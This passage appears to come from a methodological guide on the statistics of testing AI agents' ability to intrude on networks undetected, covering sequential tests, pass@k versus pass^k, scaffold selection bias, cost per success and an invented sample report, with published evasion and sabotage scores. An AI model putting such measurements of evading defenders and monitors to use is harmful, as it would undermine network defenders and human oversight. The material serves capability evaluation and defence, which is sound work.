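At a true rate of 10%, this is a fair game, since 0.9 × 1.089 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1. At any higher rate, the tester loses on average. A player who starts with 1 in a fair game and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This is Ville's inequality. The tester can therefore check after every run, stop as soon as the stake reaches 20 and claim that the rate is below 10%. The chance of making this claim falsely is at most 5%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*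 (2026) describes tests of this kind for yes/no scores and calls this ratio of probabilities the simplest option.

| Detections | Runs needed with the number fixed in advance | Runs needed when checking after every run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 36 |
| 1 | 46 | 56 |
| 2 | 61 | 75 |

A test that can continue after a detection needs seven more runs, if no detection occurs, than one that must stop at the first. Evaluators must fix the expected detection rate of 2% before the test starts. A poor guess makes the test slower but doesn't raise the chance of a false claim. Correlation between runs can raise that chance, because one batch may produce a long series of undetected runs even if the average detection rate is above 10%.

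To estimate a rate and not just test a claim, a tester can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true rate at every point in the test. Stopping at any moment is then safe. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple version that divides the permitted error among all possible stopping points. After n runs, the interval is the observed rate plus or minus

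√(ln(2/δ_n)/(2n)), with δ_n = 6 × 0.05/(π²n²).

This version is very wide. After 100 runs it gives ±26 points, compared with ±10 for an ordinary interval near 50%, and it needs 889 runs to reach ±10. It would also need 889 clean runs to show a detection rate below 10%, compared with 36 for the betting test. *AdapBench* instead builds its confidence sequence by betting against every value on a grid and keeping those not yet rejected. For low detection rates, a tester should use a betting-based sequence.

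If checking after every run isn't necessary, a few planned checks are simpler. With three checks, each could be allowed a third of the 5% chance of error. Claiming at the first check that the rate is below 10% would then take 39 clean runs (ln(0.05/3)/ln(0.9) = 38.9).

In the plan for 59 clean runs, the first detection rules out the claim, so the tester can stop there without a statistical correction. This happens after two runs on average if the true detection rate is 50%, and after about ten if it is 10%. The $9,900 for Zero Energy is therefore close to a maximum for that plan, and testing a noisy agent costs far less. But a series that ends at the first detection tends to overestimate the detection rate. At a true rate of 50%, the observed rates from such series average 69%.

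### What five or ten runs can support

Many testers can't make any of the larger numbers of runs, but a few runs can still refute a strong claim about the defence. Suppose a vendor says its monitoring catches 90% of intrusions by a given agent on a given network. If that is true, the chance of four or more undetected runs out of ten is only 1.3%, so that result is enough to reject the claim. If the monitoring really catches only half of the runs, a ten-run test has an 83% chance of producing that result. With five runs, three or more undetected would be enough to reject the claim, but the chance of seeing that many at the same 50% catch rate is only 50%.

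A single undetected success shows that this agent can reach its goal unnoticed on this network, but not how often. If one run in ten is an undetected success, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the true rate is 0.5% (1 − 0.95^(1/10)). If all ten are, the bound is 74% (0.05^(1/10)), and for five out of five it is 55%.

A small number of runs can reveal only very large differences between two agents. With five runs each, Fisher's test finds a significant difference only if the defenders catch one agent in at least four more runs than the other, such as 4 against 0. With ten runs each, 8 detections against 2 are significant, but 7 against 2 are not. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), which proposes methods for evaluating AI penetration testers, warns against treating a non-significant result from a few runs as evidence of no difference. It recommends also reporting the size of the difference,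 measured as the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. This works for graded scores such as time to detection, but it can be undefined for yes/no verdicts, because the standard deviation within each group is zero if one agent is always caught and the other never is. For those verdicts, the raw counts and an interval for the difference are clearer.

Small tests are more useful when their results can be combined. If six teams followed the same protocol with the same agent and detection stack, and each completed ten runs without the agent being detected, the combined 60 runs would support a claim that the detection rate is below 5%, provided the results did not vary much between teams. Every team that started a test would also have to publish its result, including any team whose defenders caught the agent.

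## Reporting the best run and the typical run

An agent that reaches its goal undetected in two of ten runs usually fails, but it can get past the defenders. A tester could truthfully report either its typical stealth or its best-case stealth, and the two figures can differ widely. If each run independently has a 20% chance of succeeding undetected, the chance that at least one of ten runs does so is about 89%. Readers therefore need to know which figure a published score refers to.

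### Three figures from the same runs

Let s be the chance that a single run is an undetected success. If runs are independent, the chance that at least one of k runs is an undetected success is 1 − (1 − s)^k, which evaluators call pass@k. The chance that all k runs are undetected successes is s^k, or pass^k. Chen and colleagues introduced pass@k in 2021 for models that write code, and Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 for agents that use tools and talk to users. For s = 20%, the figures are:

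| Runs (k) | At least one undetected success | All k undetected successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 89% | about one in ten million |

A tester doesn't know s, and putting the observed rate into these formulas gives biased results. The unbiased method takes every possible set of k runs from the n runs made, and finds the share of sets with at least one success (for pass@k) or with nothing but successes (for pass^k). With c undetected successes, and C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b runs from a, the estimates are

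pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) and pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k).

With 4 undetected successes in 20 runs, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 4,368/15,504 = 72%, compared with 67% from the simple formula. The simple formula underestimates pass@5 on average because it amounts to drawing runs with replacement, so the same run can appear twice in a set of five (*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, 2026).

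For pass^5, the unbiased estimate from those 20 runs is zero, because only four of them succeeded. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which covers 20 runs on each of 507 office tasks, reports the biased estimate for this reason. But for an agent with s = 20%, the biased estimate from 20 runs averages 0.13%, four times the true 0.03%. Both numbers are practically zero for a stealth report, but the difference would matter for a more reliable agent.

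According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), the attempts used to estimate pass@k must be independent, and n should be reasonably large relative to k. If n = k = 10, the estimate of pass@10 is 100% when any run succeeded and 0% otherwise. An agent with s = 20% would score 100% in 89% of such tests. The paper also criticises evaluators who count the test cases of a single submission as attempts. Counting each machine attacked in one run as a separate attempt would be a similar mistake in a stealth test.

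The tester can get an interval for pass@k by putting both ends of the interval for s into 1 − (1 − s)^k. For 4 undetected successes in 20 runs, the Wilson interval for s is 8% to 42%, so the interval for pass@10 is 57% to 99.5%.

The formulas don't hold when runs share hidden conditions. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that pass^k is then at least as high as s^k, and the same reasoning shows that pass@k is at most 1 − (1 − s)^k. Suppose a strict analyst catches every run on half of all days, and the agent succeeds undetected in 40% of runs on the other days. The average success rate is still 20%. But ten runs on the same day give at least one undetected success only about 50% of the time, not the 89% from the formula, because all ten runs are caught on half of the days.

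Differences between scenarios have the same effect. In StealthBench, Claude Opus 4.8 never succeeded safely on half of the tasks, so calculating pass@5 for each task and then averaging gives 50%, and pass^5 is 36%. Calculating pass@5 directly from the model's published safe success rate of 53.8%, as if every task were equally hard, would give 98%. A tester should therefore calculate pass@k for each scenario first and then average.

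### The case for each figure

Best-case figures suit risk assessment because retries can be cheap, as Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* points out. (Irregular is a security company that tests models for OpenAI and other developers.) At a 1% success rate and $1 per attempt, an attacker would spend an average of $100 per success, which many could afford. Attackers can also improve their tools. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) calls its results a lower bound because better prompts, longer runs or another scaffold might improve them. Repeated runs with a weak scaffold are a poor substitute for a better scaffold, so a high pass@k covers only part of that risk.

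According to *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026), tests of security agents commonly measure peak offensive capability with generous budgets. OpenAI makes 16 attempts at each scenario on its cyber range and records a pass if at least one succeeds. An agent with a 5% chance of success per attempt passes 56% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶), and one with a 20% chance passes 97% of the time. So an agent can pass even if it fails nearly every attempt. Two agents with identical 5% rates would get different verdicts in 49% of comparisons. GPT-5.4 Thinking failed EDR Evasion, a scenario that requires the agent to get past defensive software. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 17% per attempt.

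OpenAI scores its hacking puzzles with a less drastic version of the same idea, a pass@12 calculated from 16 attempts. One success in 16 gives a score of 75%, and five give 100%. The card says this figure comes from "the best set of rollouts" but doesn't explain how OpenAI chose the set. If OpenAI picked it after seeing the results, the score is higher than an ordinary pass@12.

Typical figures are useful for forecasting what defenders will face. If intruders make 1,000 attempts with an agent whose s is 20%, defenders can expect about 200 undetected successes, and no pass@k gives that number. The forecast should use the scaffolds that attackers have, which may be better or worse than the tester's.

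Stealth also differs from writing code, the task for which Chen and colleagues introduced pass@k. A programmer can generate ten programs, test them all and keep the one that works, but an intruder can't discard nine noisy attempts, because the defenders have already seen them. For CVE-Bench, a test on known types of web vulnerability, OpenAI uses a single-attempt rate averaged over three attempts. It does so partly because a consistent model might avoid defences that look for large numbers of attempts.

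Publishing both figures requires no extra testing. In the same card, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gives GPT-5.4 Thinking a mean sabotage score of 0.56 and a best-of-10 score of 0.74. But the older GPT-5.3-Codex has only one score, 0.88, which isn't labelled as a mean or a best-of-10. The gap between the two models is 0.32 if it is a mean and 0.14 if it is a best-of-10.

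### When detection ends the campaign

Pass@k doesn't account for the effect that a detected attempt often has on the next one. Defenders who notice an intruder may change passwords, close the way in and watch more closely.

Each attempt can end in one of three ways. It is an undetected success with chance s. The defenders detect it with chance d, whether or not the agent reaches its goal. With the remaining chance, r = 1 − s − d, the agent fails quietly and can try again. If detection ends the campaign, the agent has to succeed before the defenders first detect it, and the chance of that is

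s + rs + r²s + … = s/(1 − r) = s/(s + d).

Suppose an agent has a chance s = 0.2 of succeeding undetected on each attempt and a chance d = 0.5 of being caught. Its chance of succeeding undetected before it is first caught is 0.2/0.7 = 29%, even with unlimited attempts. That chance is already 20% after one attempt, 26% after two and 28% after three, so later attempts add little. Pass@10 for the same agent is 89%, because it counts an undetected success on the seventh attempt even if the defenders caught the agent on all of the first six.

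The detection rate therefore matters as much as s. This table keeps s at 20% and allows up to ten attempts, for which the formula is s(1 − r¹⁰)/(s + d):

| Detection rate (d) | Pass@10 | Undetected success if detection ends the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89% | 89% |
| 5% | 89% | 75% |
| 20% | 89% | 50% |
| 50% | 89% | 29% |
| 80% | 89% | 20% |

Retries can help an agent a great deal if it usually fails quietly, but hardly at all if it usually fails noisily. Readers can't tell these two cases apart from s alone, so a report should also give the number of quiet failures.

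Many real cases lie between these extremes. If the intruder can carry on after a detection with probability c, as though nothing had happened, the chance of eventual success becomes s/(s + d(1 − c)). In the example, that chance rises from 29% to 44% with c = 0.5, and to 80% with c = 0.9. In practice, s would probably also fall after each detection. Runs that start on a reset network can't be used to estimate c. That would take a separate experiment in which the defenders keep their knowledge from one attempt to the next.

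The campaign-ending model suits an attacker who wants one particular, well-defended organisation. Irregular points out that a failed attempt there can alert the defenders, lead to legal or political consequences, or close the route permanently. Pass@k fits better if the defenders do nothing about their alerts, or if the attacker has many separate targets and doesn't mind which one it breaches. With one attempt at each of ten organisations, the chance of at least one undetected success is again 89%, and the expected number is two. If the attacker can also retry at each organisation until detection, the chance rises to 97% (1 − 0.714¹⁰). This assumes that the targets are separate, which may not be true of ten companies that use the same security vendor, because a detection at one could lead the vendor to update its rules for all ten.

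### Choosing the best of several scaffolds

"Best case" can also mean the best scaffold. A tester who tries several scaffolds and reports the quietest one's result will tend to overstate its stealth. Suppose five scaffolds all have a true undetected success rate of 30%, and the tester runs each one ten times. By luck alone, the best observed rate will average about 47%, and it will be at least 50% in 56% of such tests.

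| Scaffolds tried, ten runs each | True rate of every scaffold | Average result of the best one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 38% |
| 5 | 30% | 47% |
| 10 | 30% | 53% |

The exact calculation adds up, for each possible number of successes from 1 to 10, the chance that at least one scaffold reaches it. As an approximation, the measured rate of the best of five equal scaffolds exceeds its true rate by 1.16 standard errors on average. With ten runs per scaffold, the standard error is 14.5 percentage points, so the bias is about 17 points. With 50 runs, it is about 7.5 points. An ordinary confidence interval around the best scaffold's result doesn't correct this bias, because the formula assumes that the tester chose the scaffold without looking at the result.

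The remedy is to make fresh runs with the chosen scaffold and base its reported result only on those. In this example, ten new runs will give 30% on average, however lucky the first runs were. The runs used to choose the scaffold still belong in the report, in a separate table that covers every scaffold tried.

Ten runs per scaffold may not be enough to identify the best one. If one scaffold has a true rate of 50% and the other four have 30%, the better one has the highest observed rate, without a tie, in only about half of such tests. Fresh runs would still give an unbiased estimate for whichever scaffold the tester picked, but that scaffold might not be the best one.

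Instead of choosing one scaffold, a tester can estimate the chance that at least one of several succeeds if each makes one attempt. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026), which compares tools for debugging agents, uses this estimate. If scaffold m has cₘ successes in n runs, the estimate is 1 minus the product of all the (n − cₘ)/n. For five scaffolds with 5, 3, 3, 2 and 2 undetected successes in ten runs each, it is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 84%. The estimate is unbiased if the runs are independent and the tester fixed the set of scaffolds in advance. It applies to an attacker who tries every scaffold once and can tolerate being caught with some of them.

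### Irregular's published scores

Irregular gives each model an average score for evasion, the ability to avoid detection by existing security and monitoring tools. The scores come from its Atomic Challenges, a set of short tasks that also covers network attacks and finding vulnerabilities. The figures below are from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 card and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

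| Model | Publication | Average evasion score | Challenges of all kinds solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.4 card | 48% | 19 of 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol assessment | 54% | 22 of 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol assessment | 56% | 22 of 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra assessment | 51% | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra assessment | 52% | 20 of 22 |

The scores of 56%, 54% and 52% are too close to rank the three newest models. GPT-5.6 Sol's own score changed by five points between the two assessments, more than the four points separating the three models. Irregular does not explain the change, and neither assessment gives the number of evasion challenges, the number of runs or an uncertainty interval. OpenAI repeats the averages for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 in its GPT-5.6 system card, also without run counts. Confirming a two-point gap would take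 nearly 10,000 runs per model. Irregular sensibly describes evasion as "essentially unchanged" between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

The last column shows that GPT-6 Astra never solved two of the challenges. Both must have been evasion challenges, because it averaged 100% on the other two kinds. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved every evasion challenge at least once. The two models are equally good at evasion by average, but GPT-5.6 Sol, the older one, looks better by best run. A difference in the number of attempts could explain this, since a model with more attempts has more chances to solve a hard challenge once. "Solved at least once" therefore can't be compared between models without knowing k, the number of attempts.

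OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card also contains more detailed results from AISI. On a simulated corporate network, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Readers can use these counts to run Fisher's exact test, which gives a p-value of 0.07. AISI's score for GPT-5.6 Sol on expert-level puzzles, 95.0% ± 9.8%, is less helpful because the range extends above 100%.

For FrontierCyber, a benchmark in which agents attack real software and devices, Irregular publishes "best-harness success rates", meaning the rates for the scaffold, or harness, that performed best. This is a reasonable choice for judging risk, but the GPT-5.6 Sol assessment doesn't give the number of scaffolds tested or mention any new runs of the best one after choosing it. OpenAI's card says only that the results come from Irregular's own harness. If Irregular had picked the best of five equally good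 scaffolds, luck would have raised the overall rate by up to about 2.4 points.

OpenAI's card gives the counts behind those rates:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 of 44 | 3 of 44 |
| Medium | 10 of 77 | 5 of 80 |
| Hard | 4 of 67 | 3 of 69 |
| Elite | 0 of 9 | 0 of 12 |
| All | 19 of 197 (9.6%) | 11 of 205 (5.4%) |

If each challenge counts as one independent trial, the 4.3-point gap has a 95% interval of about −1 to 10 points, which fits the card's description of the newer model as on par or slightly stronger. But each score is the fraction of challenges solved, so it doesn't show how often an agent would solve the same challenge again.

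The later GPT-6 Astra assessment gives a different total for the same GPT-5.6 Sol model: 34 of 226, or 15%. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that old and new totals aren't comparable because the benchmark tracks real products as they change. Models can be compared only on the same version of the benchmark and at the same time. FrontierCyber doesn't yet measure stealth, but Irregular may add challenges in which the agent must reach its goal without triggering specified alerts.

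### What a success costs

Instead of choosing a value of k, an evaluator can ask how much an attacker would have to spend. Irregular calls this figure the expected cost per success and calculates it by dividing the total cost of all runs by the number of successes. It published two examples:

| Challenge | Success rate | Mean cost per run | Mean cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
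|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a recently disclosed flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Cost per success makes low success rates easier to interpret, and it shows when a cheaper model is the greater risk. But it should be reported with an interval, just as a success rate should. Irregular doesn't publish the count behind its 4.16% success rate, but one success in 24 runs would give that figure. If that was the count, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the success rate is 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success could be from $190 to about $38,000.

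The cost per success also depends on the spending limit for each run, because failed runs continue until they reach it. A generous limit can therefore make success look unnecessarily expensive, so AISI suggests calculating the cost per success at several limits. In the second example, if every successful run had cost less than $8, an $8 limit would have reduced the cost per success from $965 to at most $192.

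Irregular acknowledges that cost is the wrong focus when detection has serious consequences. One way to adapt the measure is to add the attacker's loss from each detection, L:

cost per undetected success = (cost per run + d × L)/s.

With s = 0.2, d = 0.5 and runs at $10 each, an undetected success costs $50 if detection costs the attacker nothing, and $2,550 if each detection costs $1,000 in lost access and equipment. This calculation assumes the attacker can always pay to start again.

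### Single runs and accumulated results

The evaluation protocol in *From Controlled to the Wild* (May 2026) includes both kinds of figure, but it measures how many vulnerabilities AI penetration testers find, not their stealth. Evaluators report the mean and standard deviation over single runs. They then merge the findings of k runs on the same target, remove duplicates and score the merged list as one campaign.

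The researchers tried this on three deliberately vulnerable applications with 108 known vulnerabilities, running each combination of scaffold and model three times. Merging three runs nearly doubled the share of vulnerabilities found by the scaffold Strix with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The scaffold PentAGI with the same model gained less, because its runs kept finding the same things. Ethiack's *Evaluating Pentesting Agents for the Real-World Part 2*, a post from the company behind the protocol, reports that 75% of PentAGI's correct findings on one target appeared in all three runs. PentAGI's false findings also accumulated, and its merged result was worse than its average single run on a score that emphasises accuracy.

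Alerts would accumulate in the same way in a stealth test, so a tester who merges the successes of k runs has to merge the detections too. With s = 0.2 and d = 0.5, three runs include at least one undetected success 49% of the time. But the chance that they do so without a detection in any of the three is (1 − d)³ − (1 − d − s)³ = 0.125 − 0.027 = 9.8%, which is lower than the 20% for one run. Merging only the successes would leave out the higher risk of detection that comes with more runs.

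Three runs are also too few to show how much a score accumulated over three runs varies, because they give only one such score. Ten runs would contain 120 different sets of three. Those sets overlap, so their scores aren't independent, but averaging them gives a steadier estimate than a single set does. Some benchmarks publish only accumulated results. In ExploitBench, which OpenAI used for GPT-5.6, the main score credits a model with a capability if any of its five runs on a vulnerability demonstrated it, so the score alone doesn't show what a typical run achieves.

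### A sample report

This invented report gives the typical and best-case figures side by side. The tester first compared five scaffolds, then did new runs with the chosen scaffold on six networks.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition of detection | A person or triage system escalates an alert about the agent during the run or within 24 hours |
| Success | The agent retrieves a marked file within eight hours |
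| Conditions | One dated model version at the provider's default temperature; EDR with fixed rules and automatic blocking off; one analyst on shift; simulated users active; full reset before every run |
| Schedule | Ten randomised blocks on ten days, each with one run on every network |
| Every scaffold tried | Undetected successes in 12 selection runs each: A 3, B 4, C 6, D 4, E 2. The tester chose C and left these runs out of all the results below |
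| Fresh runs | 63 started, 60 valid |
| Excluded runs | 3, all because the model provider's server failed |
| Outcomes of valid runs | 18 undetected successes, 9 noisy successes, 15 noisy failures, 18 quiet failures |
| Single-run undetected success rate | 30% (95% interval 20% to 43% for these six networks) |
| Same rate with excluded runs counted | 29% if all three were failures, 33% if all three were undetected successes |
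| Detection rate | 40% (95% interval 29% to 53%) |
| Undetected successes in ten runs on each network | 6, 5, 3, 2, 2, 0 |
| Detections in ten runs on each network | 2, 1, 4, 4, 6, 7 |
| Single-run rate for similar networks in general | 30% (95% interval 7% to 53%) |
| Reason for k = 3 | The threat model gives the intruder three stolen accounts, each good for one attempt |
| At least one undetected success in three attempts | 61% (95% interval 24% to 98% for similar networks) |
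| Undetected success within three attempts if detection ends the campaign | 42% (95% interval 10% to 73% for similar networks) |

Scaffold C succeeded undetected in 50% of the selection runs and 30% of the fresh ones, so a report based on the selection runs would have overstated its stealth. The tester should also have chosen k = 3 before seeing the results, since k = 10 would have given a more alarming figure from the same runs.

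Each interval for similar networks is the average of the six network results plus or minus 2.57 standard errors. The multiplier is 2.57 instead of the usual 1.96 because there are only six results. For the single-run rate, the standard error is 8.9 points. The best-of-three figure is the average of the six unbiased pass@3 estimates. Putting the pooled 30% into the formula would give 66%, which is too high because it doesn't account for the network on which the agent never succeeded undetected.

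If there is room for only one sentence, it could be "The agent succeeded undetected in 30% of runs on these six networks, and an intruder with three attempts who has to stop when caught would succeed undetected about 42% of the time."
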